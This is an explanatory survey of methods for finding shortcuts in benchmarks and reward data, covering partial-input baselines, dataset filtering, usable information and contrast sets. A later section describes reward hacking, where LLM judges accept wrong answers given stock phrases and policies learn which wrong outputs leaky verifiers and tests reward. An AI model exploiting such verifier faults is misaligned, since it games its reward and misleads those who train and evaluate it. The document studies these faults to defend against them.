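Many benchmarks have no training set, so an auditor can't repeat the X-ray experiment on them directly. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose that benchmark makers use the test questions themselves before release, in a procedure called the Test-set Stress-Test. It can detect patterns that come from the process that generated the questions, as well as patterns that exist only in the particular questions selected for release.

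The auditor shuffles the questions and divides them into k equal parts, or folds, usually five. The auditor trains a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, answer options and correct answers in all but one fold, then uses it to answer the questions in the remaining fold. This is repeated, starting from the original model each time, until each fold has been held out once. Each question then has a bias score, s(x), from a model that never trained on it. For a multiple-choice question, s(x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it measures how close the model's answer is to the correct one. The benchmark's score is the average of all the bias scores. The procedure took 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

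This average mixes what the model learned from the other folds with what it knew beforehand. Brown and colleagues therefore also score the same model before it trains on any of the questions (its zero-shot score) and subtract:

gain = score after training on the other folds − zero-shot score

The same subtraction for a single question gives the part of its bias score that the model gained from the other questions. The table shows the results for five benchmarks, along with the accuracy of a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, when it answers the multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores, so some differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rounded scores beside them.

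| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on other folds | Gain | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (all questions) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench (multiple choice) | 25.5 | 39.1 | +13.6 | 34.0% |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

VSI-Bench asks about sizes, distances and counts in videos of rooms, and CV-Bench asks similar questions about single images. Both use questions generated from templates, and the answers follow patterns that a model can learn only from the dataset. Over half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention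 one.

MMMU, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, shows the opposite result. Training on the other folds did not help, yet GPT-4o answered more than half of the questions correctly without the image, even with its refusals counted as wrong. Its success must come mostly from pretrained knowledge. Benchmarks with similar zero-shot blind scores can still differ in the shortcuts a model can learn from training. Qwen2-7B's zero-shot score on MMStar, whose questions were chosen to require vision, is about the same as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, but training adds 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

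Learnable patterns matter for training because new questions made from the same templates share them. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video-language model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 points without it.

The split between patterns and knowledge is only approximate, however. On CV-Bench, many of the untrained model's answers began with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues scored these as random guesses. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 to 18.4 points, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. Some of the gain on numerical questions may also come from knowledge that Qwen2-7B already had but used poorly before training, such as the usual size of a dishwasher. The near-zero gain on MMMU is weak evidence too. The 847 multiple-choice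 questions cover many subjects, and each model trained on fewer than 700 of them. The gain was also larger, at 5.4 points, when Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of using probabilities.

### A faster probe, and questions that share a source

A language model's answers don't show which clue it used, so Brown and colleagues add a second version of the test with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-chosen features, such as the type of object in the question and the average size of such objects in the training folds. The forest trains in seconds on an ordinary processor, and the auditor can see how much each feature contributed. On questions about an object's size, nearly all the weight went to the average size for that type. Dishwashers in the dataset measure about 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so the video adds almost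 nothing, whereas ceiling lights vary far more. The auditor could drop the dishwashers or look for some with more unusual sizes.

The features must not contain the answer to the question being scored. A simple check is to shuffle the answers in the held-out fold, which should leave every feature value unchanged. The forest has no zero-shot score to subtract, so it can't separate patterns in the dataset from general knowledge.

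Both versions have a further problem when several questions concern the same video. If one question about a room is in the training folds and another is in the held-out fold, the model can use facts about that room, such as the order in which objects appear, that wouldn't help with a new room. Keeping all questions about a room in the same fold removes this advantage. On VSI-Bench, this lowered the forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%, mostly because of questions about order of appearance, but lowered the language model's gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The patterns the language model found must therefore mostly hold across rooms. Brown and colleagues advise reporting results with and without this grouping, since a model trained on the dataset itself could exploit both room-specific facts and general patterns.

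### Filtering out what a model can guess

Once an auditor has scored every question, an obvious repair is to remove the highest-scoring ones. An earlier method, adversarial filtering, replaced wrong answers instead. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) used it to build a dataset in which a model reads a video caption and picks the most likely continuation from four. One continuation is real, and a language model wrote the other three.

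SWAG started with 1,023 machine-written endings for each caption and kept a small set of them. Each round of filtering split the captions at random, trained classifiers on one part to recognize real endings by their style, and applied them to the other part. Fake endings that a classifier easily spotted were replaced with ones that looked more real. After many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy had fallen from about 60% to near chance. People chose the right ending 88% of the time, while the best models at the time did so less than 60% of the time.

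BERT, a stronger model, soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% from the endings alone, without the caption. The filter had removed the clues that its own classifiers could detect, but BERT used others. When the filtering was repeated with BERT as the classifier, accuracy stuck at about 75%, because all of the old language model's endings were too different from human writing. With endings from a better language model, the same procedure brought BERT down to chance.

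AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, deletes whole examples and so works on datasets without machine-written answers. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the steps. A model trained on a small sample of the data turns each remaining example into a list of numbers. The program then splits the examples at random many times, trains a simple linear classifier on one part of each split and tests it on the rest. Each example receives a predictability score:

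predictability = correct predictions while held out ÷ all predictions while held out

The program deletes a batch of the most predictable examples and repeats the process on the rest. It stops when too few examples exceed a set predictability threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

On SNLI, AFLite cut the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, compared with 88.3% for a random training set of the same size. The accuracy of a hypothesis-only version fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Deleting the same number of examples in a single pass left RoBERTa at 72.1%, so filtering in repeated passes made a difference. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. AFLite's classifiers use the premise as well as the hypothesis, so they can't distinguish an example with a giveaway from one that is just easy.

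Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite by giving the classifier only the text of each question. They call the result Iterative Bias Pruning. The auditor sets a maximum number of questions to remove, a batch size and a threshold, and then:

1. computes a bias score for every remaining question;
2. stops if no score exceeds the threshold;
3. removes the batch with the highest scores;
4. returns to the first step, unless the maximum has been reached.

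The vision-blind gap, a model's score with images minus its score without them, is used to measure the effect of pruning. Because deleting any questions can change the gap by chance, a control removes the same number at random. On MMMU, pruning 100 questions raised one model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. In 1,000 random removals of the same size, the gap ranged from 4.6 to 8.8, so the pruning had no detectable effect. This fits the finding that MMMU has few learnable patterns, although the same model's gap hardly changed on VSI-Bench either.

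### The price of a cleaner VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues made the repaired dataset they released, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with filters they wrote by hand for each type of question, not with Iterative Bias Pruning. The filters used statistics such as how close an object's size is to the average for its type, and removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions (54%). The score of the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing questions at random left it at 12.4. Iterative Bias Pruning gave gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points when it removed the same share of questions and treated each type separately. The gap did not change when the algorithm ranked all multiple-choice questions together and all numerical ones together, and removed a fifth of the dataset.

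The remaining 2,362 questions are also a different mix. The filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, leaving 54, but only 2% of the easy ones. A change in a model's score between the two versions may partly reflect this difference. For most of the seven models tested, the gap barely widened. It grew most for the two models with the highest blind scores, because those scores had the most room to fall.

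The choice of probe also affects which questions are selected for removal. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 questions and the random forest selected 1,000. Only 68 questions were on both lists, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 39. The probes ranked questions by different scores, which may explain part of the disagreement, but an auditor can't treat either list as the set of bad questions.

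Each removal also changes how well shortcuts work on the remaining questions, as with the word "no" in SNLI. In the counting dataset from the first section, 55 of 100 answers are 2 and at least 20 are 4. If an auditor deletes 50 of the problems whose answer is 2, a policy that always writes "2" earns only 0.10, but one that always writes "4" earns at least 0.40. The auditor would see this only by rerunning the audit on the remaining problems. Brown and colleagues did not rerun their test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and they warn that pruning may have created new patterns in it.

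### Measuring blind reward before training

Ye and colleagues apply the blind test to reinforcement learning data. Before training, they have the starting model answer each question 16 times with the image and 16 times without, and score the answers with the verifier they will use in training. The average success rate without images is the dataset's "blind reward opportunity". They also check that the model gets each question right sometimes but not always when it has the image, since it learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same reward.

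Even a low blind success rate can matter. If a policy guesses correctly with probability p, a group of five independent answers contains both right and wrong ones with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 0.05, this is about 0.23, so nearly a quarter of groups would reinforce a guess. Without images, the model Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on free-form answers to ordinary questions from ViRL39K, a dataset made for this kind of training.

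Ye and colleagues generated a new dataset in which guessing rarely works, rather than filtering an existing one. Each question comes with a plot of labelled points and asks, for example, for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. Many plots are paired with a copy in which that point has moved, so the same question has a different answer. The dataset's blind reward opportunity was 0.003. The researchers trained a model on this dataset with every plot replaced by a plain gray image, and tested it with the real plots. Its accuracy barely improved, whereas training with the real plots raised accuracy substantially. On an ordinary geometry dataset, training with gray images produced about half as much improvement as training with the real images in a small model, and 78% as much in a larger one.

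## What a high or low partial-input score proves

The hypothesis-only accuracies on SNLI and the blind success rates that Ye and colleagues measured before training both show how well a model can score when it sees only part of each task. A high score proves that a model can earn that much reward from partial input, but not why. A low score proves much less, because a different model, or the same model shown a different part of the task, might have scored higher.

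### Shortcut reward

Let x be a task and R(x, y) the reward that the verifier gives to an output y on that task. A restriction m removes or scrambles part of the task, so m(x) might be a question without its picture. The auditor also chooses a class of policies, such as everything that a given language model can become with a certain amount of training. Then:

shortcut reward = the highest average of R(x, π(m(x))) that any policy π in the class can reach

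The policy receives only the partial input m(x), but the verifier scores its output against the whole task. The score is the average reward on new tasks from the same source. On a fixed list of distinct questions, a lookup table would earn every reward, so the score would not show whether the dataset has an exploitable shortcut.

Shortcut reward is a carry-over from labels to rewards, not an established measure. If R is 1 when the output matches a stored label and 0 otherwise, it equals the accuracy of the best partial-input classifier in the class. Decision theorists have long studied a close relative, the value of information, whose formal study *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces back at least to Blackwell's work on comparing experiments. *Revelation Control* (2026) gives the formula for a decision-maker with information I and no limit on the choice of policy:

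V(I) = E[ max over actions a of E(utility of a, given I) ]

An auditor calculates a dataset's shortcut reward by grouping the tasks that look the same after the restriction, finding the output with the highest average reward in each group, and averaging those rewards, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. In the counting dataset without its pictures, "4" is right for all 20 questions about legs, and "2" is right for 55 of the other 80, so the shortcut reward is (20 + 55) ÷ 100 = 0.75.

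The floor is the shortcut reward when m removes the whole task, here 0.55. The full-input score is the reward when m removes nothing. An auditor should report both next to the partial-input score, using the same kind of model and the same amount of training, because 0.75 means little if the floor is 0.74. Two summaries help:

excess = partial-input score − floor

share = excess ÷ (full-input score − floor)

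A perfect counter scores 1, so the excess of 0.20 in the counting dataset is a share of 0.44. Ye and colleagues' blind retention is the same ratio with chance as the floor. The table applies both summaries to SNLI and to the two versions of the VQA dataset. Its partial- and full-input scores for SNLI come from the BERT classifiers in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019).

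| Dataset and partial input | Floor | Partial input | Full input | Excess | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, hypothesis only | 34.3% | 70.1% | 88.3% | 35.8 | 66% |
| Original VQA, question only | 27.4% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 20.8 | 63% |
| Balanced VQA, question only | 24.0% | 43.0% | 59.1% | 19.0 | 54% |

Balancing the VQA data lowered the blind score by 5.2 points. But it also lowered the floor by 3.4 points, so the blind score's excess over the floor shrank by only 1.8 points.

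### Why a baseline gives only a lower bound

Auditors can't search every policy in a realistic class, so they train or prompt one and measure its reward on held-out tasks. The best policy in the class must do at least as well, so any baseline gives a lower bound on the shortcut reward, apart from sampling error. With 400 held-out tasks and a true score of 0.60, the measured score will usually fall between 0.55 and 0.65. An auditor who tries twenty baselines and keeps the best should score it again on fresh tasks, because its lead is probably due in part to luck.

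The bound holds for the restriction and policy class tested. It also holds for any larger class, because that class contains the same policy, and for policies that see more of the task, as long as the class includes policies that ignore the extra input. So if a policy that sees only the questions scores 0.75, a policy that trains with the pictures can also score 0.75 without counting anything.

A low score shows only that one model, trained in one way, did not find a pattern. FastText scored 67.0% on SNLI using only the hypotheses, but RoBERTa later reached 72.0%, so the first score understated how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels. Proving an upper bound on the shortcut reward requires an argument about the data. If two tasks look identical once the input is restricted, and no output earns a reward on both, no policy can earn more than half the reward on that pair. The paired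 photographs in VQA v2 limit blind models in this way.

The full-input score is also a lower bound, so the share can rise or fall as models improve. On SNLI the share has hardly changed, from 66% for BERT to 65% for RoBERTa, based on RoBERTa's partial-input score of 72.0% and full-input score of 92.6%.

A high partial-input score also doesn't show that a model given the whole input uses the shortcut. As Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, the baseline is a different model, so its score shows only that the partial input contains predictive information. They also reject the alternative of training a model on both the premise and the hypothesis, then testing it on the hypothesis alone. That model was never trained on such inputs, so its answers may result from the unfamiliar input as much as from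 reliance on the hypothesis.

### Usable information

Average reward does not measure everything a partial input reveals. Suppose half of the counting questions are about things that often come in pairs, and their answer is 2 in 80% of cases. For the other half, 2 is still the most common answer, but it is correct in only 30% of cases. The best output is "2" for every question, so a policy that reads the questions earns 0.55, the same as the floor. The questions still contain about 0.19 bits of information about whether the answer is 2. *Revelation Control* makes the general point that information can help prediction and still have no value for the current decision. The information in these questions could become valuable later, for instance if an auditor deletes many of the problems whose answer is 2.

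*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a measure that counts such information. The classical measure, Shannon's mutual information, assumes unlimited computing power. By that measure, an opponent's encrypted messages reveal as much about the opponent's plans as the plain text would, because someone with enough computing power could decrypt them. Xu and colleagues instead measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of models the observer can use. Each model f takes an input and assigns a probability to each possible label.

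H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) for any f in V

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here y is the correct label and ∅ is an empty input. −log₂ f[x](y) measures surprise in bits. It is 0 if the model assigned the correct label a probability of 1, and 1 if it assigned that label a probability of one half. The usable information I_V is how much the input reduces the lowest possible average surprise. It corresponds to the excess over the floor, in bits instead of points.

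The family must include models that ignore their input, which guarantees that I_V is never negative. If V contains every possible function, I_V equals Shannon's measure. With a narrower family, processing the input can increase the usable information, as decrypting a message does. Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error in estimating I_V from a sample. The bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples and is looser for more complex families.

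Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extend the measure to single examples. They fine-tune one model, g′, on the inputs and labels, and another, g, on the same labels with every input replaced by an empty string. The pointwise V-information (PVI) of a held-out example is:

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y)

Suppose the three inference labels are equally common, so g gives each a probability of 1/3 and a surprise of 1.58 bits. For the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping", g′ gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and each of the other labels 0.05. If the correct label is contradiction, the surprise falls to 0.15 bits and the PVI is 1.43 bits. If it is neutral, the surprise rises to 4.32 bits and the PVI is −2.74, because the clue suggests the wrong label. If nine in ten such hypotheses are contradictions and the rest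 are neutral, the average PVI is 1.02 bits.

On SNLI, the per-label averages reported by Ethayarajh and colleagues have a mean of about 1.19 bits when BERT sees both sentences and 0.57 when it sees only the hypothesis. The hypothesis alone therefore provides 48% of the total, less than its 66% share for accuracy, because hypothesis-only predictions are often correct but have low confidence. The premise provides no information alone, but it adds about 0.62 bits once the model also has the hypothesis.

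A restriction can scramble the input instead of deleting part of it. When Ethayarajh and colleagues shuffled all the words in the SNLI inputs, BERT could still use about 1.11 bits of information about the label. A model can therefore predict most SNLI labels while mostly ignoring word order, and hiding one of the sentences would not expose this weakness.

Scores for single examples can be unreliable. Different models' scores correlate at above 0.80 on SNLI, but at only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with less usable information. A wrong label can also cause a very negative score. "Cynthia chewed", which CoLA marks as ungrammatical, has one of the ten lowest scores in the dataset. Overfitting also distorts the scores, because a model loses confidence in correct labels long before its accuracy drops.

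### Clues that need both halves

In SNLI, the premise alone doesn't help predict the label, but it does help when combined with the hypothesis, as it should in a task about how two sentences are related. An artifact can also be predictive only when both sentences are present, and then no baseline that sees just one of them will find it. Feng and colleagues built two datasets to demonstrate this.

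The first dataset contains three copies of every SNLI example, each with a different label, and replaces each premise with the name of its label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" then appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model gets the same input three times with three different correct answers, so it can't be right more than a third of the time. A model with both inputs can get every example right by copying the premise. A premise-only baseline could do the same, and its high score would expose the shortcut.

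The second dataset defeats that baseline too. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

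If the nine combinations are equally common, someone who sees only A knows that the pair is AB, AD or AF. These pairs have three different labels, so any guess about the label is right one time in three. The same is true of all six code words, because every row and column contains each label exactly once. Someone who sees both words is always right. Each word alone gives 0 bits of information about the label, and the two together give 1.58.

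When these code words are added to ordinary SNLI examples, a hypothesis-only model can still use existing clues such as "nobody", but the code words don't help it. Feng and colleagues also describe an extreme version in which the nine combinations are the entire dataset. Both partial-input baselines then score exactly at chance, although a lookup table with nine entries solves every example.

To look for similar patterns in real data, they gave a hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, compared with 88.3% for the full input. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the "hard" examples, usually defined as those the hypothesis-only model gets wrong (29.9% of all examples). In one hard example, the premise describes a young boy who smiles at the camera, and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The hypothesis-only model predicted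 entailment. With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted contradiction, apparently because in similar training examples a child smiles at or holds a camera and the hypothesis says that a child is crying.

Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because "camera" seems useless to a person deciding whether a boy is crying. But people often smile at cameras, so the word may be weak but real evidence from the premise. The experiment is therefore less clear evidence than the code words that the pattern is a flaw. It does show that a model can solve many "hard" examples after seeing almost none of the premise.

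An auditor can't test every restriction. A task with ten removable parts has 1,022 ways to keep some parts and drop others, not counting shuffles. As Feng and colleagues remark, someone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task. It is more practical to choose restrictions that rule out a skill the task should require. This may mean limiting the model instead of the input. Schlegel and colleagues describe tests in which a model reads each document separately and then answers questions that supposedly require combining several. If the model does well, the questions don't test the ability to combine documents.

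### High scores without an artifact

A high partial-input score may also come from knowledge that a dataset's makers would want a model to have. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" Without context, the sensible answer in 2022 was Joe Biden, but it was Donald Trump if the context was the year 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if the context was the first season of *The West Wing*. A model that isn't given the context still scores well whenever the default answer is right. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that such default answers are essential to understanding language, because speakers leave so much unsaid, and that balancing a dataset to make them useless would discourage models from learning them.

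Sometimes a model can infer the missing part of the input. Suppose a physics problem gives a speed and a time, and the auditor deletes the final question. A good student will guess that it asked for the distance and multiply. A model that does the same is rewarded for arithmetic that the problem was meant to test. A model may also be able to infer a multiple-choice question from its options, and choices-only experiments examine this possibility.

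Whether such reward is a problem depends on the intended task, as with SPR's hypotheses about which things are sentient. Brown and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained model, which shows roughly how much knowledge the model already had but not whether the dataset's makers wanted to reward it.

### Should any single word predict the answer?

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues try to avoid such judgements with a strict general rule. They argue that in a task that requires understanding language, no simple feature should carry any information about the label by itself. For every feature x_i, such as the presence of a particular word, p(y | x_i) should be the same for every label y. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" appears more often in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader doesn't judge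 a review by that word alone, because it could be negated or sarcastic. A model that relies on it has learned how reviewers tend to use words rather than how language expresses an opinion.

Gardner and colleagues use a simple model to show how such correlations arise. A writer draws examples from an unbiased source with two equally likely labels. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the writer throws the example away with probability r and draws again. Among the examples with the word, the writer keeps all of those with the favoured label but only a fraction 1 − r of the others. The favoured label's share is therefore:

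p(favoured label | word) = ½ ÷ [½ + ½(1 − r)] = 1 ÷ (2 − r)

The share is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 1 when r = 1. Collecting more data from the same writers makes the bias easier to detect but doesn't change the share.

To detect it, they calculate how far a word's share p̂ of one label is from the expected value p₀, given that the word occurs n times:

z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

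SNLI has three labels, so p₀ is 1/3. After correcting for tests on 28,000 words, a word needs a z of about 5 to be significant. A word that occurs 10,000 times and has one label in 36% of cases has a z of 5.7 and passes. A word that occurs 30 times and has one label in 60% of cases has a z of 3.1 and fails, although pointwise mutual information would rank it higher. By this test, a very large number of words in SNLI are artifacts, including "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral pairs.

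These small correlations affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. On average, the model assigned a label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for words with the highest z for that label than for words with the lowest. They admit that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the results may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

One objection to the rule is that it depends on what counts as a simple feature, which Gardner and colleagues concede is somewhat arbitrary. Schwartz and Stanovsky raise another with a tiny sentiment training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. No single word predicts the label, but a model can memorize the four word pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. If the dataset's makers also balance word pairs, so that each pair occurs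 equally often with both labels, a model can learn nothing from the dataset.

The extreme version of Feng and colleagues' code-word dataset also satisfies the rule perfectly, even though a model could cheat on every example. Its labels follow the same pattern as those in the sentiment example, where a model should learn to combine the two words correctly. One can't tell these cases apart from single-word statistics without also knowing what the task is.

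Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a toy grammar that produces sentences such as "the pizza turned out to be delicious". In this grammar, the sentiment is independent of each part of the sentence only if reviewers like pizza and sushi equally, and exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation. A richer grammar adds more conditions, so real language will almost never meet them all. Whether a word predicts the sentiment also doesn't determine whether changing the word would change the sentiment. If reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" wouldn't change a given review's sentiment. In the balanced data, a negation doesn't help predict the sentiment, but removing it from a review reverses the sentiment.

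*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this difference as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature would change an example's label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would give it the first example's label. A film director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. In "The differential will not grow", the word "not" is necessary but not sufficient, so a model has to use it without relying on it alone.

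Gardner and colleagues' test is still an easy way to find words worth examining, but shortcut reward is a better measure of how much they matter. For the word with a 36% share, a policy that always guesses the favoured label gains less than three points over chance, and only on tasks that contain the word.

### What changes when labels become rewards

With labels, the floor is the frequency of the most common label. With rewards, the policy can write anything, so the auditor has to search for the constant output that earns the highest reward. If the verifier is a language model, that output may be absurd. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that single symbols or stock phrases that introduce reasoning led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. The same dataset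 can therefore have a floor of 0.8 with one judge and close to zero with another.

Open-ended outputs also prevent direct use of PVI, which requires a probability for each possible label. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave such tasks to future work. A simple substitute is to have a model attempt each task many times with the partial input, average the rewards, and subtract the floor policy's reward on that task.

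Several different outputs may earn the reward on the same task, so counting the stored answers can understate the floor. If a verifier accepts any estimate within 20% of the true value, "10" earns the reward whenever the true value is between about 8.3 and 12.5, even if 10 is never the stored answer. If the verifier is too strict, a partial-input baseline may score low only because it formats its answers badly. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were equivalent to the stored one but written differently. Tests for code can also reject correct solutions. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), OpenAI found that the tests do so for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs.

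Classifiers and policies also learn differently. A classifier is given the correct label for every training example, including those it gets wrong, while a policy learns only from the outputs it tries. A baseline trained on stored answers may therefore find a shortcut that the policy never finds. The policy may also find outputs that none of the auditor's baselines produced. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers audited their environments beforehand and again throughout the run, using the policy's own behaviour. They made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, for faults that included leaked answers and broken tasks.

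The verifier may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi distinguish the reward that the designer intends from the one that the verifier gives. If the verifier accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of wrong outputs and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, then:

average reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × share of correct outputs

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, a policy that is right half the time earns an average reward of 0.45, and one that is never right earns 0.10. These figures assume that the verifier's error rates depend only on whether the output is correct. A policy that learns which wrong outputs the verifier accepts can earn far more.

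A partial-input baseline doesn't reveal a reward error when a policy needs the whole input to produce the wrong output. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied such errors in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks with about three tests each. A wrong program that passes these tests does so every time, so the error doesn't average out during training. Most such programs look like honest attempts to solve the problem, and a model that couldn't read the problem would be unlikely to write them. Zhang found them by sampling 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and running about a hundred extra tests on those that passed the original tests. The extra tests are also imperfect, since inspection confirmed errors in only about half of the programs that earned a reward during training but failed the extra tests.

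Moya and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from a verifier's rewards alone which of the outputs it accepts are wrong, even if they know that some are. A partial-input baseline only adds more rewards from the same verifier, so the auditor needs to independently judge the correctness of at least a sample of the accepted outputs.

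## Edited examples: testing whether a model uses the shortcut

Even when a partial-input baseline scores well, a model trained on the full input may still use all of it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare this to a person learning from examples that happen to contain giveaways. A person who sees only part of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but one who sees the whole example may still learn to do the task properly.

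Ordinary test examples contain the same shortcuts, so they can't show which of these happened, but edited examples can. For example, if the hypothesis "Nobody is sleeping" contradicts its premise, an auditor can rewrite the premise so that the hypothesis becomes true. The correct label is then entailment, even though the word "nobody" still suggests contradiction.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a general procedure in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. They take a test example x and a measure d of how different two inputs are. The neighbourhood of x contains all inputs x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, for some small ε. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood, usually of inputs whose correct answer differs from that of x. In practice, an expert decides what counts as a small edit instead of calculating d.

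A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every example in it right, including the original:

contrast consistency = contrast sets answered entirely correctly ÷ all contrast sets

One example comes from NLVR2, a dataset in which a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. The original sentence, which is true, describes two chow dogs of similar colour and pose, face to face in one image. Three edits change the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". A fourth keeps the sentence and replaces a photograph. The sentence is false in all four edited versions. A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to the original and the fourth edit, so it gets one of them wrong and fails the set.

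Consistency also distinguishes the two policies in the counting example, which earn the same average reward. Suppose an auditor pairs each picture with a copy that contains one more object. A policy that always writes "2" never gets both right. The bad counter, which is right 55% of the time, gets both right in about 30% of pairs if its mistakes are independent.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. The editors were researchers who knew the datasets well, in most cases their original makers. They worked without looking at a model's answers, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model's faults. The table shows how a leading model of the time scored on each dataset, measured by accuracy or the nearest equivalent.

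| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Check a sentence against two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews as positive or negative | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Put events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Decide which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
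| DROP | Count and calculate from a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out who or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Use common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

Every model did worse on the edited examples. To check whether these were harder, researchers who had not made the edits answered samples from four of the datasets. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points. Their largest drop was on Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1 points, so harder examples may explain part of the model's drop.

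Low consistency does not always mean that a model ignores the edited part, since the model needs several right answers to pass one set. On IMDb, a model that scored 93.8% on one version and 84.2% on the other, with unrelated mistakes, would get both right in 79% of pairs (0.938 × 0.842), close to the actual 77.8%. For UD English, the same calculation gives 30%, but the model reached only 17.3%. The phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The model almost never changed its answer when the end of the phrase changed, and apparently relied on the words before it.

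### Edits as training data

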